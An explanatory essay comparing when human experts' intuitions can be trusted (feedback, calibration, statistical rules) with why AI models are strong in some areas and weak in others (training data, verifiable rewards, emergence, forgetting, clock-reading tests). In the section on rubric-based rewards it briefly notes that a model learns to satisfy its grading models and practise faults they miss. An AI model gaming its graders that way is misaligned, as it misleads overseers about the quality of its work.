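Hiring managers have a different problem, because they see how their recruits turn out but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose a manager hires 20 out of 100 applicants and 16 of them do well. Her 80 per cent success rate is evidence of good judgement only if a smaller share of the rejected applicants would have done well. If 64 of those 80 would have, the rate is the same in both groups, and she did no better than she would have by choosing at random.

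Feedback can also be accurate about errors in only one direction. A shop manager who orders 100 coats and sells 70 learns that 70 people wanted one. If she sells all 100, she learns only that at least 100 people wanted one. Feiler, Tong and Larrick found in 2013 that this kind of feedback makes people underestimate average demand over time, even when they know the principles of managing stock and have an incentive to be accurate.

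People may fail to correct their judgement even when the feedback is good. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and interviews, and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. The training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless as predictions. Knowing this did not weaken his feeling that he understood the next candidate.

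### Which professions do well

By the early 1990s, psychologists who studied decision-making had found that experts showed poor judgement, while those who studied thinking and memory had found impressive skill. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that the two groups disagreed because they had studied different kinds of work. The decision-making researchers had looked mainly at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while the others had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the material does not change.

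Kahneman and Klein reproduce Shanteau's lists. The experts who performed well were livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Those who performed poorly were stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

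James Shanteau thought that these features of the work separated good performance from poor:

| Where experts do well | Where experts do badly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge people's behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
| Outcomes are fairly predictable | Outcomes are less predictable |
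| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The same task comes up again and again | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks down into parts | The problem does not break down |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Predictability, repetition and feedback match Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The case for some of the others is weaker. Forecasters predict the weather well even though it never stays the same, so unchanging material can't be essential. Agreement among experts and good decision aids may be results of skill in a field as much as causes of it. Fields can also change columns. Medicine probably belonged mostly in the right column during the centuries when doctors bled their patients without realising that it did harm. Controlled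 experiments have since moved much of it to the left column.

The lists also compare professions with very different standards of success. A chess master has to beat other players, but a judge's sentence often has no agreed right answer to compare it with, so it is hard to say how badly judges do.

### Expert at part of the job

Kahneman and Klein think that fractionated expertise is the rule in professional life, so they aren't surprised that some professions appear on both lists. For example, auditors can be good with unpaid invoices but poor with fraud, and weather forecasters are better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at forecasting hail.

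A weather forecaster uses the same training and instruments to predict rain and hail, but she gets far more practice with rain. If she forecasts rain every day, she gets 365 results a year. If hail falls in her area on three days a year, there will be about 30 hail days in ten years, and she may never hear of some of them because the hail fell on empty fields. The cues for hail may also be weaker. Either too little feedback or weak cues could make her hail forecasts poor, so it is hard to tell from her results which matters more.

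Experts' skill can depend on how they receive information. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 study by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman, who asked doctors to diagnose skin diseases. Some doctors saw a photograph, some read a list of the features visible in it, and some read the list before seeing the photograph. Trainees were more accurate when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate when they used the list, although everything on it was true. They seem to have learned to pick out the important features by eye, whereas the list mixed important features with irrelevant ones. A hospital that sent its dermatologists written descriptions instead of pictures might get worse diagnoses.

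Experts and their clients have trouble seeing where these boundaries lie. A financial analyst may get plenty of feedback on her short-term judgements about a company and become justifiably confident in them. Her long-term judgements feel much the same to her, but the feedback on them is late, sparse and ambiguous.

### Rain and pneumonia

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals. The US National Weather Service has issued chance-of-rain forecasts nationwide since 1965, so its forecasters must routinely put a number on their uncertainty. According to Larrick and Feiler, when forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time. By contrast, people who are 90 per cent confident of a prediction are typically right only about 70 per cent of the time.

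Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler also tested forecasters on other questions, running three experiments in four of the service's offices (*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, 1973). One asked forecasters for a range of temperatures and the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. The Denver experiment, with four experienced forecasters, compared ranges of fixed width with ranges of varying width. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler reviewed experiments and routine forecasts and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

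Physicians did less well in another study conducted during ordinary work. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, a reprint of research from 1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians treating possible cases of pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability that their patients had the disease. But they took account of how much the presence or absence of each symptom mattered, and they seemed to correctly use how common pneumonia was.

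This combination is less strange than it sounds. Suppose three patients have true chances of pneumonia of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and a physician puts them at 20, 40 and 80 per cent. She has ranked the patients perfectly and knows that the third is four times as likely to be ill as the first. Her figures are simply four times too high. Such a physician would be a good guide to which patient to X-ray first, but a poor guide to whether an individual patient should worry. (These figures are invented.)

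Feedback probably explains part of the difference between the professions. A forecaster gets clear feedback on every forecast. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may prescribe antibiotics, and if the patient recovers, she may never find out whether he had pneumonia. Larrick and Feiler add that the patients who come back to a doctor are not typical of those she has treated, so they can mislead her about how well her treatments work.

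Incentives may also push doctors' estimates upwards. Missing pneumonia does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so it is sensible to order one even when the probability of pneumonia is small. But doctors can mistakenly raise their estimate because they have a good reason to act, which is easy to do if nobody asks for the estimate separately. Weather forecasters are asked for the estimate itself and don't have to decide how people should act on it.

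Neither study varied feedback or incentives, so this explanation is an inference. Forecasters also have far more practice at stating probabilities, whatever feedback they get. But Larrick and Feiler report that experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses are nearly perfectly calibrated too. Both groups also see results quickly and face consequences for their mistakes.

### Experts against simple rules

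Even well-calibrated experts may be less accurate than a simple rule. In 1954 Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical rules. The predicted outcomes included success at college and violent behaviour. The rules used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

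William Grove and colleagues extended the comparison in 2000 to 136 studies, mainly in medicine and clinical psychology. Rules did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Rules had a large advantage on tasks such as predicting college marks, suicide attempts and the length of stays in psychiatric hospitals. A tie also favours the rule, since a rule is usually cheaper to apply.

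Human judges often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much this inconsistency can matter. He gave 29 clinicians the results of an 11-scale personality test from 861 patients whose diagnoses were already on record, and asked them to say whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each scale, and used those weights as a rule for judging new cases. The rules almost always did better than the clinicians they were based on.

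A standard formula from the study of judgement helps to explain this result. In simplified form it is

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Accuracy here is the correlation between a person's judgements and the outcomes. Rₑ, the validity of the environment, measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. Rₛ measures how consistently the person applies her own weights, and G measures how closely those weights match the best ones. The formula leaves out any knowledge that a weighted sum can't express. If Rₑ is 0.6, G is 0.9 and Rₛ is 0.7, a clinician's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.38. A rule that copies her weights has perfect consistency, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Even a rule with the best possible weights would reach only 0.6.

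Most of the tasks that Grove and colleagues reviewed had weak or confusing cues, so Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that experts are simply incompetent. The rules were often wrong too, but they erred less often than the clinicians because they picked up weak regularities and applied them every time. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians missed a strong cue that the rule used. They think rules also beat people when the cues are so good that people err only through lapses of attention, and they give automatic trains at airports as an example.

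A statistical rule also requires people to know which variables to include and to be able to measure the outcome. There must be plenty of similar past cases, and conditions must not change so quickly that the rule goes out of date. Personal loans meet these requirements, and Kahneman and Klein regard replacing loan officers' judgement with statistical rules as a clear improvement. House fires mostly do not meet them, since a commander can't wait while someone measures the variables.

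### What firefighters and nurses know

Klein and others who study experts at work reply that comparisons with rules miss much of what experts do well. In 1986 Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco studied how fire commanders decide under time pressure. Most commanders thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognised the kind of fire they were facing, imagined carrying out a plan that suited it, and went ahead if they foresaw no problem. If they foresaw one, they changed the plan or turned to the next most plausible option.

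Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported in 1993 on nurses in newborn intensive care. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. The researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew out a set of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Further work with nurses from another hospital confirmed the findings and led to a training programme for new nurses.

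The nurses are the stronger case, because a blood test can independently check their judgement. They also show a limit of statistical rules, since nobody could have put these cues into a rule before the researchers found them. But interviews about particular incidents are a poor way to count false alarms, which matter because a nurse who suspected infection in every baby would also detect every real infection early.

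The two research traditions also measure experts against different standards. Field researchers often identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and compare them with less experienced people. Meehl's followers compare them with the best available rule. An experienced nurse could easily outperform a beginner and still do worse than a rule based on the cues she had discovered. The field studies show that valuable intuitions exist, but they don't show that people should keep making the final judgement once the cues are known.

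### Political forecasts, long and short

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent many years collecting experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and published the results in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein, these highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler describe political pundits as only marginally better than novices.

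Kahneman and Klein blame the environment for failed forecasts of large historical developments, arguing that these are too complex to forecast and that the task is "simply impossible". They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

The thought experiment is good evidence that tiny accidents can change history, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict. The experts' failure is weaker evidence of such a limit, because experts will do no better than novices if a field has no valid cues or if nobody has had the chance to learn them. Political experts rarely had that chance, since they could make vague predictions and explain away the ones that went wrong. In Tetlock's own study, simple statistical rules such as extending recent trends did better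 than the experts, so the events can't have been wholly unpredictable.

Later forecasting tournaments gave participants much of the feedback that pundits lack. From 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as a leader losing office by a certain date. Most questions closed within about a year, and the organisers scored every forecast. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. The best forecasters from one year tended to stay well ahead in the next, which luck alone would not explain. Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) lists these "superforecasters" with bridge players and weather forecasters as evidence that good calibration is possible.

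The tournaments show that some people can forecast politics with skill. This doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein, whose claim was about long-term forecasts. We also can't tell from the tournaments whether feedback made the best forecasters good or mainly helped the organisers find them, though training did improve forecasts somewhat.

Twenty-year forecasts are hard to test in the same way. A forecaster who started at 30 would see her first results at 50 and might get one more set before she retired. Even if valid cues to the distant future exist, no one lives long enough to learn them by practice.

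## How AI systems become strong in some areas and weak in others

A language model gets good at what its training lets it practise, much as a weather forecaster gets good at predicting rain. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further on conversations, instructions and problems that a program can mark. Each step improves some abilities more than others, so a model can do hard tasks and still fail at easy ones. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk. Leading models that can reorganise a 100,000-line program may still advise him to walk because it is so close.

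Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, attributes this unevenness to what developers put into the training data and to whether a computer can check the answers. Researchers have since tested parts of both explanations.

### What the training text contains

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model receives part of a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the passage breaks off after saying that a professor gave a student a lower grade than he..., so "deserved" and "expected" should be likely and "grapes" very unlikely. A training program then adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to make the word that actually came next more probable. The model therefore gets a lot of practice at skills that help predict many passages and little at skills that people rarely use in writing.

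GPT-4's success at decoding a simple cipher depended heavily on how likely the answer was as a sequence of words. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues gave it messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding steps are the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was likely and 13 per cent when it was unlikely. A person who had learned the cipher might decode a strange message a little more slowly, but would hardly lose three-quarters of their accuracy.

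Karpathy uses chess as an example of the data explanation. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He thinks this was mainly because someone at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess data, though some people took it as a sign of general progress. OpenAI researchers confirmed in 2023 that GPT-4's pretraining text included chess games, but only those by players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a version trained without the games, so outsiders can't tell how much the games contributed.

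*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) extends the data explanation to abilities that people use constantly but seldom write down. Text records what people said and did, but less often how they noticed a mistake or decided to try another approach. The researchers asked three leading models to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board and the movable pieces, but could not reliably supply legal positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program had already loaded chess software that could have detected the error, but the model didn't use it to check the position.

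Mineault and colleagues also point out that the tests AI companies publish with their new models seldom cover such abilities. This is weaker support than it seems, because they use an existing classification that sorts mental abilities by how far AI research has explored them, and the least explored group was almost bound to have few tests.

### What the input leaves out

Some weaknesses come from how a model receives its input. Software cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and gives the model a number for each. "Strawberry" may arrive as two or three tokens instead of ten letters, which helps explain why models miscounted its letters. A model can learn how to spell a token from other text, but it has to learn this separately for each token, whereas a child who can read sees the letters in the word.

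For images, a separate network called the vision encoder first turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model then processes much like tokens. In *Vision Language Models Are Blind*, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues (2024) gave four leading models of the time seven very easy tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The models averaged only 58 per cent accuracy, although they scored well on tests with much more complicated pictures. The vision encoders' output contained enough information to solve the tasks, but the language models failed to turn it into correct answers.

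In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025), Yijiang Li, Qingying Gao and colleagues tested 230 models on twelve concepts from developmental psychology, including the idea that hidden objects continue to exist and Piaget's conservation of quantity. The models did worse on the basic concepts than on more advanced ones. Larger models were better at the advanced tasks, but size helped much less with the basic ones, and sometimes not at all. The researchers also changed details in some questions to reverse the right answer while keeping the rest of the picture the same. By this measure, larger models understood the concepts no better than smaller ones, and seemed to rely on familiar surface features.

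Babies learn about objects and space years before they can read a diagram, while a model can answer questions about diagrams without a secure grasp of what happens to an object behind a screen. One common explanation is that models lack bodies. The Yale Review's essay argues that people learn by intervening in the world, and a model in pretraining can't push a cup off a table to see what happens. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network learns about the world by learning to predict text accurately. The basic errors count somewhat against his view, but they don't show that a model needs a body. If the vision encoder has registered that two circles overlap and the language model still gets it wrong, a better connection between the encoder and the language model might be enough to fix the error.

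### Practice that a program can mark

After pretraining, developers can train a model on problems with verifiable rewards, which come from automatically checking whether an answer is correct. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, names mathematics and code as the typical subjects. An arithmetic answer can be compared with the known result and code can be run against tests, but there is no similar check for a letter of condolence.

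Karpathy's November 2025 blog post *Verifiability* sets three conditions for this kind of practice. The model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. He expects rapid progress on tasks that meet these conditions, possibly beyond the level of top experts. Skill at other tasks has to come from imitation or from whatever carries over from the first kind, so creative and strategic work lags behind. His conditions resemble those Kahneman and Klein set for trusting a person's intuition, but a computer can make attempts far faster than a person can.

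Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* attributes most of that year's progress to training of this kind. Models stayed about the same size, but companies gave them much longer runs of reinforcement learning, using computing power originally intended for pretraining. Karpathy adds that models develop strategies in these runs that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

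Companies have ignored many tasks that a program could mark, so verifiability can't be the whole explanation. In his 2026 talk, Karpathy therefore summed up the pattern as "verifiable" plus "labs care". Code is valuable, so companies build many practice environments for it. Yet he complains that models still write bloated and brittle programs, and that he could not get one to keep simplifying a small piece of his own code. He suspects that their training doesn't adequately reward elegance. This is one programmer's experience, but it fits the explanation, because an automatic test can catch a wrong result much more easily than clumsy code that produces the right one.

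Several studies have tested whether gains in one area spread to others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than twenty publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved as much in other areas, such as planning or following instructions. The training method made a large difference, however. When the team trained copies of one model only on mathematics, those trained with reinforcement learning also did well in other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at general tasks.

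Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to six subjects with checkable answers and found a pattern that connects Karpathy's two explanations. Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, when trained on other subjects. To improve at logic puzzles, simulations and tables, which are much rarer in that data, they needed training on those subjects specifically. Reinforcement learning seems to carry over best to subjects in which the model already has plenty of relevant knowledge.

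A model that improves at mathematics and code may not become more reliable on facts. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, a reasoning model stronger than o1 in both areas, gave false information 33 per cent of the time on an internal test of facts about people, compared with 16 per cent for o1. It also gave more correct answers, because it made more claims overall, but its extra training in reasoning had not taught it when to refrain from making a claim.

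These tests all used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score them. There is much less evidence on whether improvement carries over to areas such as personal advice or strategy. Some developers instead try to make such work partly checkable. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and a second model marked the answers. This worked better than having the second model give a single overall rating without a checklist. Karpathy similarly thinks that a council of language models could mark writing, and that almost anything can become verifiable to some extent. But the model being trained learns to satisfy the marking models, so it also practises any faults that they or the checklist miss.

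### The order in which skills appear

Researchers can see when a model acquires each skill by testing checkpoints, the copies that developers save during pretraining. Leshem Choshen and colleagues (2022) found that models with different designs, starting points and training text learned grammatical rules in a similar order, even though some ended up much better than others. Oskar van der Wal and colleagues (2025) compared fifty training runs of small models, across five sizes and ten random starting points, and found that the runs followed highly consistent courses, apart from a few outliers.

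Linnea Evanson, Yair Lakretz and Jean-Rémi King (2023) compared 48 small models with children aged between 18 months and six years. Like the children, the models learned linguistic skills in a regular order, and some but not all of the stages matched the children's. Even the skills that a model mastered last began to improve in the first steps of training, so it was learning easy and hard constructions at the same time but at different speeds.

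When researchers compare models of different sizes, some skills seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more did much better. Wei and colleagues collected many such jumps. If these jumps are real, nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do from the results of smaller ones.

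Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer is twenty symbols long and gets credit only if every symbol is right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, and errors are independent, its average score is p²⁰. As p rises from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent, the score rises from about 1 to 12 to 82 per cent, so steady improvement on each symbol looks like a sudden jump in ability.

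Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two measures. One gave credit only for an exactly matching answer and the other only for choosing the right option. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's progress in arithmetic became smooth. By choosing a harsh enough measure, they could also make ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching might hide gradual progress.

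Later work supports part of the original claim. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their error at predicting text fell below a threshold, even when performance was scored with smooth measures. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on artificial tasks from different random starting points. Some runs learned a skill and others didn't, and the proportion that did rose gradually with network size. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could therefore see a sudden jump, even if the average over many runs rose smoothly.

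The choice of measure therefore explains many of the abilities that seem to appear suddenly, but probably not all. A sharp rise in exact answers also matters in practice, even if smoother measures show gradual improvement, because some tasks, such as calculating a total in accounting, require every digit to be correct.

### Tests that hide a skill

The wording of a question can hide a skill as effectively as harsh marking can. Piaget's youngest subjects sometimes failed because an adult had asked them the same thing twice. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) investigated whether such extra demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. They tested four skills in 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using an easier and a harder method for each skill.

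The easier way to test word prediction is to read off the probability that the model gives to the last word of a passage. The harder way is to first ask the model, in words, what is likely to come next, so it also has to make sense of the question. For grammar, the easier way is to check whether the model gives "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "chairs", and the harder way is to ask it which sentence is more correct.

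The other two skills were forms of reasoning. The easier test compares the probabilities a model gives to answers supplied by the researcher, and the harder test requires the model to write its own answer. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5 per cent, gives $3 a probability of 3 per cent and spreads the rest over other answers (these figures are invented). It passes the easier test because it rates $1.50 as more likely than $3, but on the harder test it will write the right answer only about one time in twenty.

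The harder methods generally lowered the scores, and smaller models usually lost more. This difference was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and one kind of reasoning (completing patterns of digits), but not for problems like the one about the coat, on which the larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of one model, OLMo 7B, on word prediction and digit patterns. Both skills showed up earlier in training when tested with the easier methods.

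Guessing may account for part of the gap in reasoning. A model with no reasoning skill gets half the questions right by chance when it has to choose between two answers, but almost none when it has to write one. This gap will narrow with training even if the model had no hidden skill at the start. Word prediction provides better evidence because both methods measure the probability of the same word, and neither rewards lucky guesses. The models in this study had no training in following instructions, so having to interpret a question probably hurts chat systems less.

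Hu and Frank's results are also relevant to the dispute about emergence. If a small model can do something only when the test is simple, the model size at which the ability seems to appear depends on the researcher's choice of test.

### A small network with a hidden gap

In a large model, nobody can list all the intermediate steps that a task requires, so it is hard to find the step that failed. Tsiokos (2026) avoids this problem in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by training tiny networks on a game whose rules are completely known.

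In each round the network receives a board of four weights, each in one of five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A total of 1 or less makes the board low, a total of 2 or more makes it high, and anything in between makes it neutral. A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network must output the probabilities that the next board will be low, neutral or high. The correct answer is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) when the switch is off and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) when it is on.

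A good prediction therefore requires both the total in slot 1 and a memory of earlier boards. Training supplies neither. It only corrects the network's predictions based on which kind of board came next.

The average error of the three networks on ordinary sequences was about 0.0003 bits or less. A predictor with perfect information about the current board but no memory would have an error of 0.0135 bits. Tsiokos then constructed 576 histories, each starting with a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. Each network's probabilities were off by about 0.25 on its worst history.

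That second figure is on a different scale, since it is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. If a network treats the switch as on when it is off, the error is (1/4 + 0 + 1/4)/2 = 0.25. On their worst histories, then, the networks did about as badly as if they had the switch completely wrong. A run of eight neutral boards has a probability of about 1 in 65,000, so a failure after such a run would hardly affect the average.

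Tsiokos tested what the networks had learned about the slots with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular quantity from a network's internal state. Training raised the share of new boards on which a probe could read the total in slot 1 from 26–37 per cent to 97–98 per cent. For the four slots that the game doesn't use, the share fell from 24–37 per cent to 5–10 per cent. In another version of the game, which required all five totals, the probe read each of them on 88–95 per cent of boards. Training thus made totals easier to read only when the game required them, though the networks may still have held the other totals in a form that this kind of probe could seldom find.

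Even for slot 1, later networks of the same kind put some boards in the wrong category. Nearly all of these boards had totals close to a boundary, where a small error is enough to make a network read a low board as neutral. Tsiokos tried several changes to the networks and counted how many of the 24,435 possible boards the networks misread with each change. Each cell of the table gives the counts for three networks with different random starting points.

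| Change | Misreadings without it | Misreadings with it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the correct probabilities, not on which board happened to come next | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |
| Connect the totals that the network computes to its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Supply exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, not as quantities | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |

The second change is the most instructive. Those networks had learned to produce the totals, mostly correctly, as a separate output that played no part in the prediction. Connecting that output to the prediction removed about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the misreadings. The vision models that failed to notice overlapping circles may have had a similar problem, since their encoders also held information that never reached the answer. But none of the connected networks passed all of Tsiokos's tests of prediction,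 and even exact totals were not always enough. Nearly half of the serious failures he examined in one group of histories remain unexplained.

This is a preprint by a single author, Tsiokos, who also developed the general theory that inspired the game. The networks have about 40,000 parameters, so GPT-3 is more than four million times larger, and there were only three training runs for each condition. The experiment shows that a network can make large errors even when its average performance is excellent and a probe succeeds, and it identifies some causes in these networks. It is not yet known whether the same causes produce unevenness in large language models.

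### What further training repairs and damages

Developers can often repair a known weakness with more training, but fixing one failure doesn't necessarily fix others. Karpathy says that developers have patched the failure on the question about the letters in "strawberry". Models that answered that question correctly could still fail the question about the car wash.

Reinforcement learning makes a model succeed more regularly at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models solved more problems on a single attempt after such training, but that the original models solved more when given many attempts at each problem, often hundreds. The training had made the models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) found that longer training on more varied tasks could produce solutions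 to problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The narrowing is therefore probably avoidable, but developers won't notice it if they look only at first attempts.

Training a network on one skill can also damage another. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a small network that learned to add one to a number, then lost much of this skill while learning to add two. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network stores both skills in the same connections, so an adjustment that helps with one can spoil the other. People forget too, but a child who starts on the two times table doesn't usually forget the ones.

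Tsiokos found that networks can quickly lose a skill when they are trained only on another. He took three networks that computed every slot's total perfectly and trained them only to predict the next board. After a single adjustment with the usual settings, they still had the right totals in 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases. Adjustments a tenth of the size left at least 1,468 cases correct. When he prevented the prediction errors from altering the part that computed the totals, that part stayed perfect. In a related experiment, networks that kept practising the totals alongside the prediction ended up with at most 16 errors in 24,435 boards.

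Mixed practice has helped large models as well. In 2022 OpenAI found that training GPT-3 on human feedback to follow instructions had made it worse at some tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Mixing some of the original kind of text into the new training greatly reduced these losses. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation of examples, even when both bring a model to the same level on the new task. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to what the model already does. Huan and colleagues' results with mathematics are consistent with this. Developers can therefore limit forgetting, but they have to retest old skills to know whether they need to.

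### Whether the gaps are closing

A model's scores can rise without its abilities becoming more even, since its best abilities may be improving fastest. Some gaps have narrowed, however. Gemini 3 Pro was more even than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two tests that Morris and colleagues used as an illustration. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1 in 2024 and found that it did much better than earlier models in many cases, but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text. Training in reasoning had therefore reduced this weakness without removing it.

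Li and colleagues' results on basic concepts are less encouraging, because larger models improved more on the advanced tasks than on the basic ones. The Yale Review's essay also argues that strange failures have persisted as models have improved. It cites research at Apple in which irrelevant remarks made models much worse at simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, regardless of the kiwis' size. Such examples date quickly, though, and the models in that research are now old.

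To find a pattern that would outlast particular examples, Mineault and colleagues divided each model's 80% time horizon by its 50% time horizon. The 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, but the ratio stayed at about 0.2. The ratio for people is 0.04, so their success rate declines more slowly as tasks get longer. The researchers think that people are better at noticing and recovering from their mistakes, and that this difference has not shrunk since GPT-4.

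At a given horizon, a lower ratio means more success on long tasks but more failures on short ones. On METR's logistic curve, a model with a one-hour horizon and a ratio of 0.2 succeeds on 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour ones. A person with the same horizon and a ratio of 0.04 would succeed on about 65 and 35 per cent. The ratio is also sensitive to the choice of curve, and it comes mostly from software tasks, so it provides little evidence about unevenness between fields.

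If Karpathy is right that progress depends on what companies care about, some weaknesses will be fixed much faster than others. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" was easy to notice and made the companies look foolish. A weakness in a field with few customers and no automatic way to grade answers could last much longer, especially if the people who rely on the model cannot tell when it is wrong.

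## How reliable AI judgement is in different fields

Well-known examples of AI weakness can go out of date within months. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), contrasts AI's gold-medal performance in mathematics with its difficulty reading clocks. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems within the competition's time limit. In March 2026, the best model on a test called ClockBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, read about half of the clock faces correctly, while people read about 90 per cent correctly.

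Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 analogue clock designs, and tested eleven models and five people. The best model scored 13.3 per cent and the people 89.1 per cent. He keeps the full set of questions private to keep them out of training data, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max led the models with 66.7 per cent, compared with 90.7 per cent for people, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). The gap between the best model and people shrank from 76 percentage points to 40 and then to 24 in a year.

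The models in the AI Index also made much larger mistakes than people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, but the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Mixing up the hands can cause an error of that size, such as reading three o'clock as a quarter past twelve. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2025), who gave models extra training on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models improved on familiar designs but not on photographs of real clocks or on dials with unusual features, such as thinner hands.

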